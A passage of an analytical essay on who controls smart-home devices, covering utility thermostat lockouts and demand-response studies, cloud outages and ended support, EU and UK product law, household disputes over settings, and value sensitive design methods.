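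Other studies found different results. In *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events*, which uses records Ecobee owners donated for research, residents overrode 35% of the utility's interventions. Craig, Vaishnav and Wildstein, in *Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior*, found that only about 15% of participants left a given event, but that their leaving halved the cooling savings. In the last hour of an event, overrides even pushed cooling demand above what it would have been without the programme. A likely reason is that a house that has been warming for two hours needs its air conditioner at full power once someone turns the setpoint back down.

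Utilities therefore have a motive to discourage overrides. Under its Minnesota terms, Xcel reviews each customer's opt-outs every year and may change the terms for people who opt out often, or remove them from the programme. A resident can opt out on any particular afternoon, but may lose the $25 by doing so too often.

Sarran and colleagues found that outdoor weather, event length, how often a household normally changed its setpoint and its earlier experience of demand response all helped to predict overrides. *Impact analysis of personalized thermostat demand response* uses more than 151,000 interactions with Ecobee thermostats to examine software that predicts each household's comfort and adjusts the event to suit it, instead of raising everyone's setpoint equally. This could spare people who suffer in the heat, but it could also shift the burden to people who rarely touch the thermostat,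 some of whom may be old, ill or unsure how it works.

### Who has to press the button?

Bailey, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Take the Load Off*, tested how much it matters whether the household or the utility has to act. They worked with a large Canadian utility for about 17 months from February 2022. An app notified households 21 hours and again two hours before each three-hour "peak event", and the utility paid them a few dollars if they used less electricity than usual during it. Each household had its own random timetable of events, so the researchers could compare a home in an event with the same home at other times, and with homes that had no event at that hour.

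Households were invited at random to one of three programmes. In the manual programme, residents had to turn things down themselves. In the "Tech" programme, the utility fitted electric heaters, water heaters or car chargers with remote controls that residents could operate from the app. The "Central" programme used the same equipment, but the utility operated it unless the resident pressed a button to opt out.

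| Programme | Who had to act | Households that joined | Average cut in electricity use during events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | The resident, by hand | 59% of those invited | 5.3% |
| Tech | The resident, through an app | 48% | 4.8% |
| Central | The utility | 42% | 26.3% |

The remote controls made no detectable difference on average when residents had to operate them themselves. Money had little effect either, as households did not cut their use any further during some evening events that paid up to twice the usual reward. When households in the first two programmes never opened the app on the day of an event, they saved about 2%. Central households that ignored the app still saved about 22%.

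Bailey and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is time and attention, which is plausible given how small the rewards were. A household that cut its electricity use by 26% would have earned one Canadian dollar. Few people will reorganise an evening for that, even if they would welcome the dollar and a cleaner grid. The Central programme gave them both without the effort. Households in the Tech programme had also volunteered to save electricity and owned the equipment to do it, but mostly did not. This is good evidence for Umbrello's view that automation can serve people's distal reasons better than they do themselves.

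It is weaker evidence that residents approved of each event. Households in the Central programme opted out for only 4% of the devices involved, which Bailey and colleagues take to mean that customers were willing to let the utility manage them. But their main finding is that people do not press a button in an app, even when paid to. The same people may have failed to press the opt-out button for the same reason. Some clearly did press it when uncomfortable, because nine in ten opt-outs were for thermostats, whose effects people can feel.

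The results may not hold for all households, because everyone in the study owned a home and had already downloaded the utility's app, and more than half of those invited to the Central programme did not end up in it. The utility also helped to pay for the research, which had not been peer-reviewed. The paper gives too little attention to a difference by income. After adjusting for the programme and the household's appliances, the researchers found that homes with incomes above C$150,000 cut their use by about ten percentage points less than homes with incomes below C$50,000. Bailey and colleagues attribute this to the higher value of rich households' time. The difference also means that poorer families did more to balance the grid.

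### The case for a shared grid, and the objection from consent

An electricity grid needs supply to match demand at every moment. *Electricity Demand Response* (O'Connor, 2026), a briefing for Colorado's legislature, explains that if demand exceeds supply, the imbalance can damage equipment and cause long blackouts. A utility that cannot find more power may then disconnect one area after another for short periods, which is called a rolling blackout. A few hours at 79 °F is a mild imposition compared with a blackout, which stops air conditioning, lifts and medical equipment, and affects people who never agreed to anything.

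Demand response also saves money on ordinary days. Utilities keep some power stations idle for most of the year to meet the highest peaks, and these stations are among the most expensive to run. O'Connor cites a 2025 assessment that demand response could meet about 6.5% of peak demand in America's organised wholesale markets. The average household in the Canadian experiment used 1.8 kW, so a 26% cut frees less than half a kilowatt, but 22,000 such households would together free about 10 MW for other customers.

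The saving has a drawback, because the heaters and tanks have to catch up afterwards. In the Canadian homes, electricity use jumped as soon as an event ended. If a utility ends the event in every home at the same minute, it may create a new peak in place of the old one. Bailey and colleagues suggest starting or ending the event at different times in different homes.

These benefits explain why a utility might refuse overrides in an emergency. When one resident turns the dial back, the others have to make up the difference, much as Mary's neighbours would have had to put up with her loud music at midnight. A programme that fails whenever the weather is very hot is of little use to a grid operator. Members had also been paid every year to accept a risk that had never materialised before.

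The objection from consent is that people can give up control only if they know they are doing so. The Sabbath-observing families had chosen their restriction and knew when it would end. Talarico had no warning, and the house belonged to his partner. Google requires the person who joins its programme to be the utility's account holder, so a spouse, a lodger or a visiting parent may be subject to terms that somebody else accepted. Xcel's Minnesota terms also say that the company may change them at any time, but a resident cannot be said to have agreed to a rule that did not exist when she enrolled.

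The lockout also affected only about 1.5% of Xcel's 1.5 million Colorado customers, who gave up control of their cooling to protect the supply of all the others. They had volunteered and received some money, but the $25 annual payment was set for small changes that people could cancel. Nobody had asked how much they would want for a change they couldn't cancel.

The shared benefits justify some mandatory events, but not a power as broad as the one Xcel used in Colorado. The Minnesota terms already require an outside body to declare an emergency before the utility can lock anyone's thermostat, which prevents the company from using the lock merely to avoid buying expensive power. A maximum indoor temperature, and an exemption that households with a sick or elderly member could claim in advance, would address most of the remaining concerns. Neither would reduce the benefit to the grid much,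 since few homes would need them on any one day.

### When the company's servers fail

Xcel had a reason for what it did, but people can also lose control of their devices because of a fault. On 20 October 2025, this happened to owners of Eight Sleep beds, whose heating and cooling depend on software that runs on Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out computing power to much of the internet. When part of AWS went down at about three in the morning on the American east coast, some beds became unbearably hot and others stayed in a sitting position, according to 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People's $2,700 Smartbeds*. One woman had to unplug hers.

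AI Incident Database's *Incident 1243* records that the beds reportedly stayed at their previous settings. This is usually sensible for a thermostat that loses its connection, because a house set to 20 °C can safely stay at 20 °C. But a bed may be partway through a warm-up that should end after ten minutes, and a sleeper cannot easily get up to operate a computer. The safe setting depends on the device and what it was doing when the connection failed, so somebody has to think about it beforehand.

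Eight Sleep's chief executive, Matteo Franceschetti, apologised the same day and promised to make the product "outage-proof". BNN Bloomberg's *Smart bed company reveals new outage mode after AWS crash* (2025) reports that, one day after the failure, the company began to distribute an "outage mode" that lets the app communicate with the bed while the cloud service is down. The speed is to the company's credit, but it also suggests that sending every command through a data centre was a choice, and that engineers could have designed the bed differently before the company sold it for $2,700.

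The outage is a clear example of a tracking failure without any competing reason. Xcel overrode residents' thermostats to protect the grid, but nobody benefited when the beds stopped responding to their owners. Responsibility is also easier to assign than the number of companies suggests. AWS caused the fault but had no way of knowing that a sleeper in Boston was too hot. The bed's designers knew that cloud services sometimes fail, and only they could have prepared the bed for it.

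### Updates and ended support

A manufacturer can also take control away from owners when its servers are working properly. In January 2016 some Nest owners woke up in cold houses because a software update from the previous month had drained their thermostats' batteries. Nest had meant the update to improve thermostats that were already working. The owners had not asked for it, and many did not know it had arrived.

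On 25 October 2025 Google ended support for the first two generations of the Nest Learning Thermostat (2011 and 2012) and a European version from 2014. Residents can still turn the dial and the thermostat still follows its schedule, but it no longer receives software updates and its owner can no longer control it from a phone. The man in Yang and Newman's study who turned up the heat from a tablet by his bed would now have to get up to do that. For someone who has difficulty walking, or who manages the heating for an elderly parent in another town, remote control may have been the main reason to buy the device.

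Google gave six months' notice and offered discounts on newer thermostats. Fourteen years is also a long life for consumer electronics, but an ordinary thermostat can last for decades. The security researcher Cody Kociemba, who wrote software to restore the lost functions, then reported that the disconnected thermostats were still sending information to Google, including temperature changes and whether someone was in the room. If he is right, Google was still collecting data from thermostats that their owners could no longer control remotely.

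The American firm Belkin went further with its Wemo range of smart plugs and light switches. It set 31 January 2026 as the date its app and cloud service would stop working for most of them, including some that were only a few years old. Owners who had already connected a compatible device to Apple's home system could keep using it, because that connection runs inside the house. Most other owners could only control their devices by hand, using the physical button.

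In such a case, the company has stopped paying for servers and engineers, as its terms probably allowed. The household has done nothing wrong, and the device isn't faulty. The people who made the decision understood it well and would accept that it was theirs, so the tracing condition gives no grounds for complaint. The problem is that the buyer could not foresee when the company would stop paying.

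### What the law requires

A household harmed by one of these decisions will want compensation, an explanation or a working device, and has to look for them in several laws. What Xcel's customers in Colorado can get depends mainly on the programme's terms, the state's utility regulator and the general law of contract and negligence. The European Union has more specific rules for connected products, and Britain has some of its own. These rules take effect on different dates and exclude different devices.

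| Law | When it applies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) | Products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026 | Older products; free open-source software supplied outside a business; purely financial losses |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act (2024/2847) | Reporting duties from 11 September 2026, the rest from 11 December 2027 | Apart from reporting, products put on the market before December 2027, unless someone substantially modifies them later; medical devices |
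| EU Data Act (2023/2854) | From 12 September 2025; its design rules cover products put on the market after 12 September 2026 | Most products from very small and small firms; conclusions that a company draws from the data |
| EU AI Act (2024/1689), Article 14 | From December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | All AI systems that the act does not class as high-risk |
| UK Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 | From 29 April 2024 | Most computers, smart meters, medical devices and car chargers |
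| Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021, in Great Britain | From 30 June 2022, with security rules from 30 December 2022 | Everything except home and workplace car chargers |

The Product Liability Directive would help Irene most, if she lived in the EU and had bought her learning thermostat in 2027. She would have to prove that it was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused the harm, but not that anyone had been careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive counts software as a product and also covers digital services that a device needs to perform one of its functions. Its introductory text gives the example of a voice assistant that controls other products. Irene could therefore have a claim against the company behind a home agent as well as against the maker of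 a thermostat.

She would still struggle to show what went wrong inside the software, but the directive lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence if her claim is plausible. The court must presume a defect if the company refuses, and can also presume one when technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and a defect is likely. A manufacturer cannot defend itself by showing that the thermostat was safe when it left the factory if the danger came from a later update under its control or from its failure to supply a necessary safety update.

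The directive covers death, injury, damage to other property and the loss of personal data files, so a resident cannot use it to claim for discomfort or a high bill alone. Her right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, and Google supported the oldest Nests for longer than that. The directive also applies only to defective products, and Xcel's locked thermostats worked as intended. A European customer who fell ill during a similar event could argue that a thermostat is defective if it can lock at any temperature. If that argument failed, she would have to bring a claim against the utility under national law.

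Liability without fault also differs from the tracing condition, because a company must pay even if nobody there understood the risk. That gives the company a good reason to appoint someone who understands such risks, but the directive does not require it to.

The Cyber Resilience Act comes closer, because it imposes duties in advance. Manufacturers of connected products must assess and document the security risks, and correct vulnerabilities throughout a support period. That period must reflect how long people are likely to use the product, and last at least five years unless the product has a shorter life. At the time of purchase, buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support ends. The owners of Wemo plugs would have benefited from such a date. But the duty concerns security support, so a manufacturer could meet it and still close the service that lets owners change the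 heating from a phone.

The act also covers remote services that a device needs to function, and requires manufacturers to protect a product's essential functions even after an incident. A bed like Eight Sleep's would arguably breach this rule if users could not turn down its temperature during an outage. However, the act is mainly about attacks, and regulators have not yet decided how far the duty extends to an ordinary failure at a cloud company.

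Under the Data Act, Irene could obtain her thermostat's readings free of charge and have them sent to an adviser or a repair firm. She could learn what the sensor recorded that evening and when the setpoint fell. But she might never see the mistaken prediction that her house is empty on Thursdays, because the right covers the data that her use of the device generates and generally not what the company's software infers from them.

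Britain's simpler 2022 act bars manufacturers from selling connected devices with a shared or easily guessed default password. They must also publish a way to report security problems and state the minimum period for which they will supply security updates, though the act does not set how long that period should be. The password rule would have done little to protect the families in the Ring case, since the intruders mostly used passwords that customers had chosen.

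The British rules for car chargers go much further in protecting the user's control. A home charger must normally be set to avoid peak hours, but its owner can change those hours and override demand response. The charger must keep charging if it loses its network connection. To prevent a sudden jump in demand, it waits a random period of up to ten minutes before it starts charging, but the owner can cancel the delay. The only overrides it must block are those that would endanger someone. If similar rules had applied to Xcel's thermostats, Talarico could have changed the temperature setting.

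The Energy Act 2023 lets British ministers make similar rules for other energy-smart appliances, such as heat pumps and household batteries, and license the companies that control them remotely. The act itself does not give residents a right to override, so ministers have to decide for each appliance whether to include one. That decision is harder for a heat pump than for a car charger because people can become ill in a cold house.

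Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closer to the philosophical theory than anything else in these laws. It requires providers to design a high-risk AI system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, avoid trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. Another article requires organisations that use such a system to assign this oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it, which is close to the rule that responsibility should not exceed authority or ability.

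Very few household devices will have to meet this standard. The act's list of high-risk uses includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but this covers the infrastructure, not household thermostats. AI that serves as a safety component in a gas boiler might qualify if the boiler needs an independent inspection before sale. Software that only signals the boiler to produce heat almost certainly does not, even if it sets the wrong temperature in a sick woman's bedroom. The duty to assign competent overseers would not apply in the home in any case, because the act exempts people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes.

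## Whose wishes should the system follow when residents disagree?

When Xcel locked the thermostats in Colorado, it locked them for everyone in each house, including people who had never joined its programme. A resident who buys the thermostat, opens the account and chooses the settings can do much the same to the rest of the household.

A shared home has several users, though designers often speak of "the user" of a device. A thermostat has one setpoint, but the people in the room may have good reasons for wanting 22 °C, 26 °C or no cooling. The tracking condition does not determine whose reasons should prevail when they conflict.

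### Air conditioning and hot water in 21 families

*You Can't Just Automate It* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied how 21 Taiwanese families use energy and argue about it. The researchers spoke to 23 parents and 23 children aged 7 to 12 during visits of two and a half to three hours. Each family first showed them around the home, pointing out where it used water, electricity and gas. Parents drew floor plans, children drew the devices they used, and the researchers interviewed them separately. Parents and children then marked where they often disagreed, reconstructed one dispute on a storyboard, and designed a device that might have helped.

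Fifteen parents mentioned 27 °C as the recommended energy-saving setting for an air conditioner, but it did not suit everyone. Angela kept to it, but her children went to their father's room, which he cooled to about 22 °C. Samantha's husband liked a similar temperature, which was sometimes too cold for their children. She looked in on them before bed and raised the setting to about 26 °C if they had wrapped themselves tightly in their blankets. Melissa had one son who got hot easily and another who got cold easily. She avoided a low setting, gave the boys different blankets, and turned the older one's fan towards the floor once he was asleep. Even an accurate air temperature sensor could miss this difference between the boys.

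Brandon, an engineer, and his wife Ashley disagreed about how hot their water should be. He capped their gas water heater at 42 °C because he thought it was wasteful to heat water more and then mix it with cold. Ashley had grown up in a family that never lowered the maximum, and 42 °C felt cold to her. In winter she raised it to 50 °C. Brandon then found his shower too hot and turned the heater back down, and Ashley sometimes discovered this only after she had undressed. She told the researchers that he did not respect the temperature she wanted. She eventually gave in and now adjusts the heater herself before she showers.

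Part of this dispute is about facts. Brandon was right that hotter water loses more heat in the pipes, but the loss is probably small. If the pipe to the far bathroom holds two litres, leaving it full of water at 50 °C instead of 42 °C wastes about 0.02 kWh. Heating 60 litres by 20 °C for the shower takes about 1.4 kWh. Mixing in cold water wastes no additional energy, because the shower then uses less hot water. These figures might have changed Brandon's mind about the waste, but they would not have settled whose shower the heater should suit.

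### Who configures the system and who adjusts it

In these families, fathers more often configured the technology, and mothers more often adjusted it when the settings no longer suited the day. Ten fathers used automatic schedules for the air conditioning in children's bedrooms. Brandon set one up for his and Ashley's daughter Emma, who doesn't always fall asleep at the same time. The schedule was meant to remove a chore, but Ashley still has to wait until Emma is asleep and start the automatic shut-off by hand. If she forgets, Brandon finds the air conditioner running the next morning and messages her about it.

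Other mothers could not make such adjustments without help. Heather had to use her husband's phone to change the air conditioning schedule. "He's the one who introduced it, so he is in control," she said. Another father, Tyler, sometimes disabled a wall control so that his wife could not turn on the lights by voice in the morning. She thought the voice assistant was broken, so she had no reason to raise it with him.

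In *We Just Use What They Give Us*, Koshy, Park and colleagues (2021) call people like Tyler "pilot users", who introduce new functions to the home, and people like Heather "passenger users", who do not. They concluded from an online survey and one-hour interviews that this division is common in shared homes. They also found that a smart home reflects its pilot's values, which makes it harder for passengers to fit the devices into their daily lives.

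In *Who's In Control?* (2019), Christine Geeng and Franziska Roesner studied how such tensions develop. According to *You, Me, and IoT* (2020), they found that tensions arise when people choose and install devices, during regular use, when something goes wrong, and over the long term. Many came from differences in power, technical skill and interest. *A Survey of User Perspectives on Security and Privacy* (2022) notes that their study had only 18 participants, and that control of the devices followed existing relationships, such as those between parents and children. The Taiwanese study describes an exception, a family whose Google Home understood eight-year-old Henry best and his mother worst, so she asked him to repeat her commands when it didn't respond.

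A pilot also benefits when an argument ends without agreement. In *Thermostat wars?*, Sintov, White and Walpole (2019) asked one adult in each of 112 households in Columbus, Ohio, every evening for two weeks whether anyone had adjusted the thermostat and whether the household had discussed the temperature. Participants reported discussions on 243 days. They described agreement from the start on 55 of those days, a compromise on 58 and an unresolved conflict on 31. The other reports were too vague to classify.

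Contrary to their expectations, Sintov and colleagues found that people were less likely to report a thermostat adjustment on days with conflict. People were more likely to report one after an agreement or compromise. An unresolved argument thus tended to leave the temperature unchanged, which favored whoever had set it. Over the two weeks, women reported being uncomfortable on an average of 0.77 days, compared with 0.21 for men. The study surveyed only one person in each home, nearly all of them graduates, and recorded only 31 conflicts. The researchers also could not establish who had started each conversation, or how many people dealt with discomfort without mentioning it, for example by putting on a sweater.

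### Can a family agree on what counts as waste?

Hong and colleagues distinguish collective goods, which a family broadly shares, from plural and contestable goods, on which family members hold different but legitimate views that may never converge. Thrift came closest to a collective good. Every family talked about not wasting energy, and 18 parents described thrift as a virtue passed from one generation to the next. Comfort, safety and enjoyment were usually plural and contestable. Amanda, for example, stood outside the bathroom getting angrier about what she saw as wasted water, while her son Ethan enjoyed singing in the shower and lost track of time.

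The distinction affects design. Switching a light off automatically saves as much energy as having a child remember to do it, but it teaches the child nothing about thrift. Hong and colleagues therefore want devices to leave some of these tasks to people. For contestable goods, they want settings that residents can question. For example, the system might show whose comfort a cooling rule serves, or who made an override and why, and a default might expire unless the family renews it.

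The water heater is a hard case for this scheme. Brandon defended 42 °C as thrifty, and thrift was the value the family supposedly agreed on. Family members may agree that they should not waste energy but disagree about which uses are wasteful, and a device has to act on a particular temperature. If its designers treated energy saving as a settled family value, they would be taking Brandon's side. Some safety questions should also be less open to argument than the scheme suggests. For example, a minimum bedroom temperature for Irene, the 78-year-old with a fever, should not depend on whether her relatives find it extravagant.

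The study is good evidence of how these conflicts work, but weak evidence of how common they are. The families were heterosexual couples with children, mostly from northern Taiwan and with fairly high incomes, and all had experience with devices they considered smart. The researchers visited at one point in time, so they could not follow an arrangement through the seasons. They interviewed only one parent in 19 of the 21 families, so Samantha's husband, for instance, never gave his own account of the air conditioning. Only eight fathers took part, so someone else must have described at least two of the ten fathers who used bedroom schedules.

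### Guests, tenants, children and others without an account

Young children cannot reasonably have equal authority over a boiler, but their needs should still affect what it does. In one Taiwanese family, when the schedule turned off Charlotte's air conditioning, she noticed within five minutes and began to cry. Melissa sometimes punished her sons for leaving lights on by forbidding them to use the lights at night, which scared them. A lighting system that enforced her rule strictly would leave a frightened child in the dark even when a parent might have relented. Children also notice things that adults miss. Mia, who often reminded her mother to turn off the air conditioning, found a gas flame that her father had left burning all night.

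Older relatives may be unable to use the controls. Isabella's grandmother did not speak English and preferred physical switches. When she visited, she turned the air conditioner off by hand, and the family later found that its schedule had not turned it back on. The wall switch was the only control she understood, although someone who knew only the schedule would call her use of it a user error.

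Tenants may disagree with someone who does not live in the home, such as a landlord. Hong and colleagues cite research on rented homes where residents live with technology they did not choose or install and cannot fully control. A landlord who caps the heating saves money or protects the boiler, but does not have to live in the colder home. Such a disagreement can be harder to settle than one between a couple, because the tenant may have to write to an agent and wait for a reply.

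In *Understanding and Improving Security and Privacy in Multi-User Smart Homes*, Zeng and Roesner (2019) include guests and household employees among the people who may need to use or configure devices. Cobb and Bhagavatula (2021) held focus groups and surveyed 386 American adults about such people. Participants who owned no smart devices were often uncomfortable with the idea of having them at home, but worried less about devices in homes they entered for work. Many hoped that visitors and owners could settle privacy questions by talking openly.

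That is a reasonable hope for a dinner guest, but a cleaner or nanny who objects to a camera may keep quiet to protect her job. A live-in carer is in an even harder position because her employer's settings also apply to the room where she sleeps. Workers who express little concern may not mind the devices, or they may not expect to have a say.

### When one resident uses the system against another

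The discussion so far assumes that residents disagree in good faith. *Security and Privacy Perspectives of People Living in Shared Home Environments* (2024) describes problems in shared homes, from mild annoyance to intimate partner violence that connected devices make easier. *Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?* (2020) concludes that the devices of the time gave abusers more power than victims and proposes properties for "abuse-resistant" devices.

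An abuser who controls the devices in a home has reasons for what he does and can be held accountable for it. A system that obeys him, like the weapon that carries out an unlawful order, could therefore satisfy both of the theory's conditions even though his partner has no control at all.

Several protections would help without requiring a company to judge the residents' relationship. Every adult in the home should be able to see who has access to its devices. Lights, heating and locks should have physical controls that work without an account. Someone who stays in the home after a separation needs a way to remove the other person's access without that person's consent, and support staff need training to handle these requests.

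Some features that help ordinary families could be dangerous in an abusive relationship. A record of who changed each setting, and why, might have helped Tyler's wife understand her lights, but an abuser could also use it to see what his partner had been doing and when. Everyone should therefore be able to see who has access to the system, but not detailed histories of each person's actions. Even a protective change may alert an abuser, so it is safer to speak to a domestic abuse service before making one.

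### Five rules and one water heater

Brandon and Ashley's water heater is a useful test for rules about ordinary disagreements because both of them have understandable reasons. The heater can't give them different temperatures at once, but it can respond to both of them. If Ashley's reasons change, the water temperature should be able to change too, even if she doesn't always get her way. For example, she might come home chilled by the rain and want her water 4 °C hotter than usual.

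| Rule | Usual water temperature | What happens when Ashley wants 4 °C more |
|---|---|---|
| The owner decides | 42 °C, if Brandon counts as the owner | Nothing |
| The last command wins | 42 °C or 50 °C, depending on who changed it last | She gets it, until someone changes it back |
| Averaging | 46 °C for both | The water gets 2 °C hotter |
| Room-by-room authority | 50 °C in her bathroom, 42 °C in his | She gets it in her own bathroom |
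| Negotiation | Whatever they agree | It depends on whether she can reopen the agreement |

Many devices have roughly followed the first rule. Jang, Chhabra and Prasad (2017), in *Enabling Multi-user Controls in Smart Home Devices*, point out that a device shared by the whole home is often tied to the buyer's account, and that other people typically have complete access or none. *KRATOS* (2019) describes a similar problem but notes that some smart locks offer guest access that expires. The rule makes it clear who should answer for the settings, and it suits a parent who sets a safe maximum for a small child. Between two adults, it makes the heater track only one person's reasons. In a rented flat, that person may be a landlord who doesn't live there.

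Brandon and Ashley were in effect living under the second rule. It favours whoever is more persistent or has the app on their phone, even though it seems equal. The heater also uses the setting chosen by the last person to change it, rather than by the person now in the shower. A simple improvement would be to let each change expire at the end of the shower it was made for, so that Ashley's 50 °C setting never surprises Brandon.

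Averaging gives everyone some influence over the heater but may suit nobody. At 46 °C, Ashley's shower is cooler than she likes and Brandon still has to add cold water. Averaging also rewards exaggeration, because Ashley could raise the average to 50 °C by claiming to want 58 °C. Using the middle value instead would prevent this. But Emma, like her father, prefers cooler water, so the middle value would always be 42 °C and Ashley would never get the temperature she wants.

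A designer could also give people different weights. If Brandon's preference counted three times as much as Ashley's, the weighted average would be 44 °C. *Harness-MU* (2026) proposes such weights for AI agents with several users, based on each person's level of authority in an organisation, so using them at home would require someone to rank a wife and a husband by authority.

Room-by-room authority is the best of the five rules for heating and cooling when each room has its own control. Angela's children were already using a version of it when they moved to their father's cooler room. Zeng and Roesner built a prototype that included access controls based on location. The rule doesn't help people who share a bedroom, and it needs adapting for a single water heater. The person in the shower could have authority over the water temperature during the shower, which would track both Ashley's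 and Brandon's reasons almost completely. The household would still need to set an upper limit to prevent scalding and decide together how much hot water it could afford.

Residents cannot divide up decisions about costs and shared rooms in this way, so they have to negotiate. Nicole, another of the Taiwanese mothers, asked, "When everyone wants to control the same device, who should it listen to?" She answered that the family must first agree on matters such as a comfortable temperature, and that someone always has to compromise. Negotiation can bring out reasons that no sensor detects, but it favours people who argue well and have time to argue. Tyler wanted to avoid it altogether and said that the best way was "no communication", but his automation would have left the disagreement in place and taken away his wife's chance to express it.

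### Could a home agent settle the argument?

Several research projects use software to help resolve conflicts. *SHACR* (2026) uses a language model to explain in plain words why two household automations conflict, then propose a repair from a limited set. *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025) describes a way for a robot to weigh people's arguments for their preferences instead of averaging the preferences. In *Negotiating Comfort* (2025), language models with assigned personalities play the members of a family and choose a heater setting. In early runs, the models sometimes suggested 1 or 100 degrees, until the researchers supplied a table of sensible temperatures. Because the families were simulated, the results do not show whether real families would accept the decisions.

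Serving several residents poses a more basic problem for a home agent built on a language model, because developers normally train such models on conversations with a single "user". Requests from different people therefore arrive in the same channel. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested 26 models on invented office scenarios with several users. Nearly all carried out instructions less accurately when users made conflicting requests. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2% to 86.8%, and that of GLM-5.3, the best model overall, fell from 94.2% to 91.2%. The researchers warn that without a clear rule for conflicts, a model may favour whoever words a request most assertively.

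These tests were easier than a family dispute in that each conflict had a correct answer, because the researchers had ranked the users by authority. Yang and colleagues say that the ranking was part of the test, not a recommendation, and that people should be able to contest an assistant's decision. Brandon and Ashley have no such ranking, so a model could follow its instructions perfectly and still have no correct temperature to choose.

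*S5-SHB Agent* (2026) sets out a sequence of rules for when separate software agents send conflicting commands to one device. A command from the safety agent always wins. Otherwise a language model decides and, if that fails, the system scores the agents, partly by how often their past commands were accepted. The last resort is a fixed order of priority. Putting safety first is sensible, but the scoring step is more doubtful, since people may accept a setting only because they are tired of arguing. If the system counted every command that nobody reversed as accepted, Ashley's decision to stop fighting over the water heater would count in favour of 42 °C.

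## How does value sensitive design turn a value into a device requirement?

When a family argues about a water heater, the rule that settles the argument was usually in the heater's software before they bought it. An engineer chose that rule, perhaps without noticing there was a choice. Value sensitive design gives engineers a way to notice such choices and work through them with the people they affect.

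The human-computer interaction researcher Batya Friedman began developing value sensitive design with colleagues in the mid-1990s. In 1999 she and the psychologist Peter Kahn joined the computer scientist Alan Borning at the University of Washington and set up a laboratory for it with him. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, describes a method that combines conceptual, empirical and technical investigations throughout the design process.

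### What counts as a value

Friedman and David Hendry's 2019 book, which Umbrello quotes, defines values as what matters to people in life, particularly from a moral point of view. An earlier list names 13 values that matter for information systems, including privacy, autonomy and accountability but also courtesy, calmness and protection of the environment. *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* (Umbrello and van de Poel, 2021) reproduces the list.

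Some researchers reject fixed lists and prefer to ask the people affected. Umbrello and van de Poel see weaknesses in both methods. A list may omit something that matters in a particular home, but residents may fail to mention an important value, and designers may never meet the right residents. A team can reduce both risks by interviewing people before showing them a list, then using the list to look for gaps.

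Interviews also bring up wishes that a designer has no duty to serve, such as a landlord's wish to know how often his tenant showers. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposes a test for such cases in *Design for values*, where a property is a value in a given context only if it corresponds to a reason for responding favourably to the thing that has it. A car's safety passes this test, but its red colour probably doesn't. The definition suits the tracking condition because it links values to the reasons a system should follow, though people can still disagree about which reasons are good.

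Friedman and her colleagues also hold that values arise in the interaction between people and technology, so neither the device nor society determines them alone. *Applying Value Sensitive Design to Location-Based Services* (Kegalle, Salim and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that replaced office windows with plasma screens showing live video of a nearby public plaza. The screens served the office workers' wellbeing by making the offices more pleasant, but they intruded on the privacy of people crossing the plaza, who appeared on them without having explicitly consented. To work out which values a device supports, a designer therefore has to find out who will live with it and how, as well as examine the device itself.

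### Three kinds of investigation

In a conceptual investigation, the team works out whom the technology may affect, which values are at stake, what those values mean and where they may conflict. An empirical investigation uses interviews, surveys and observation to find out what people value and whether the team's definitions match theirs. In a technical investigation, the team examines how existing mechanisms help or hinder those values and what it could build instead. According to Public Sphere Project's *value sensitive design*, a team can start from a value, a technology or a context of use.

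Each investigation is meant to correct the others. Suppose a team is redesigning the learning thermostat that let Irene's house go cold while she was ill in bed. In the conceptual investigation, the team identifies warmth, thrift and privacy as the values at stake, and assumes that an empty living room means an empty house. Older people then say in interviews that they spend sick days in the bedroom. The engineers find that a second sensor would detect them there, but would also record when they sleep and whether they are alone.

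This technical finding raises a conceptual question about what privacy requires in a bedroom. The team could take two designs back to the residents, one with the extra sensor and one with a fixed minimum temperature that needs no sensor. If the team had done each investigation only once, it would probably have installed the sensor.

### Methods that suit a home

*A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) lists 14 methods, and the 2019 book lists 17. Many of these methods adapt familiar techniques from social science and design.

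Stakeholder analysis separates direct stakeholders, who use a system, from indirect stakeholders, who are affected by it without using it. For a video doorbell, the people who answer it on their phones are direct stakeholders, and the child across the street whom it films every morning is an indirect one. Kegalle and colleagues argue that designers need particular help accounting for people who share a physical space with a service but never open its app, such as the neighbours of holiday flats. In a survey they cite, only 30% of American respondents believed Airbnb guests cared about the neighbourhood's wellbeing.

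A value scenario is a short story about a technology in use. It covers indirect stakeholders, widespread adoption and effects over many years, which product stories tend to leave out. A manufacturer's story about a thermostat might show a satisfied owner in the first week, while a value scenario might be set in the twelfth year, when the owner has sold the house, the company has ended support and the new residents don't know the password.

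The Envisioning Cards help a team think of such situations. The original set has 32 cards, sorted under stakeholders, time, values and pervasiveness (what happens when a technology spreads widely). Each card has a theme and a picture on one side and a short design exercise on the other. *About VSD*, a page by the Washington laboratory, reports that designers in the United States used the cards to explore how mobile phones could help keep homeless young people safe.

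In a value-oriented interview, the researcher asks whether a feature is all right or not all right, and why. Two women may object to a camera in the hall, one because she fears hackers and the other because she fears her husband. A stronger password would help the first but not the second.

The method of value dams and flows narrows design options in two steps. The team first discards the dams, which are options that even a small share of stakeholders strongly oppose. It then favours the flows, which are the remaining options that many stakeholders like. Suppose that 70 of 100 residents like the idea of a speaker that listens for coughing at night, but eight strongly object. The team would discard the speaker even though most residents like it. This protects minorities, though the designers still have to decide how many strong objections make an option a dam.

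### Asking people about "smart" devices

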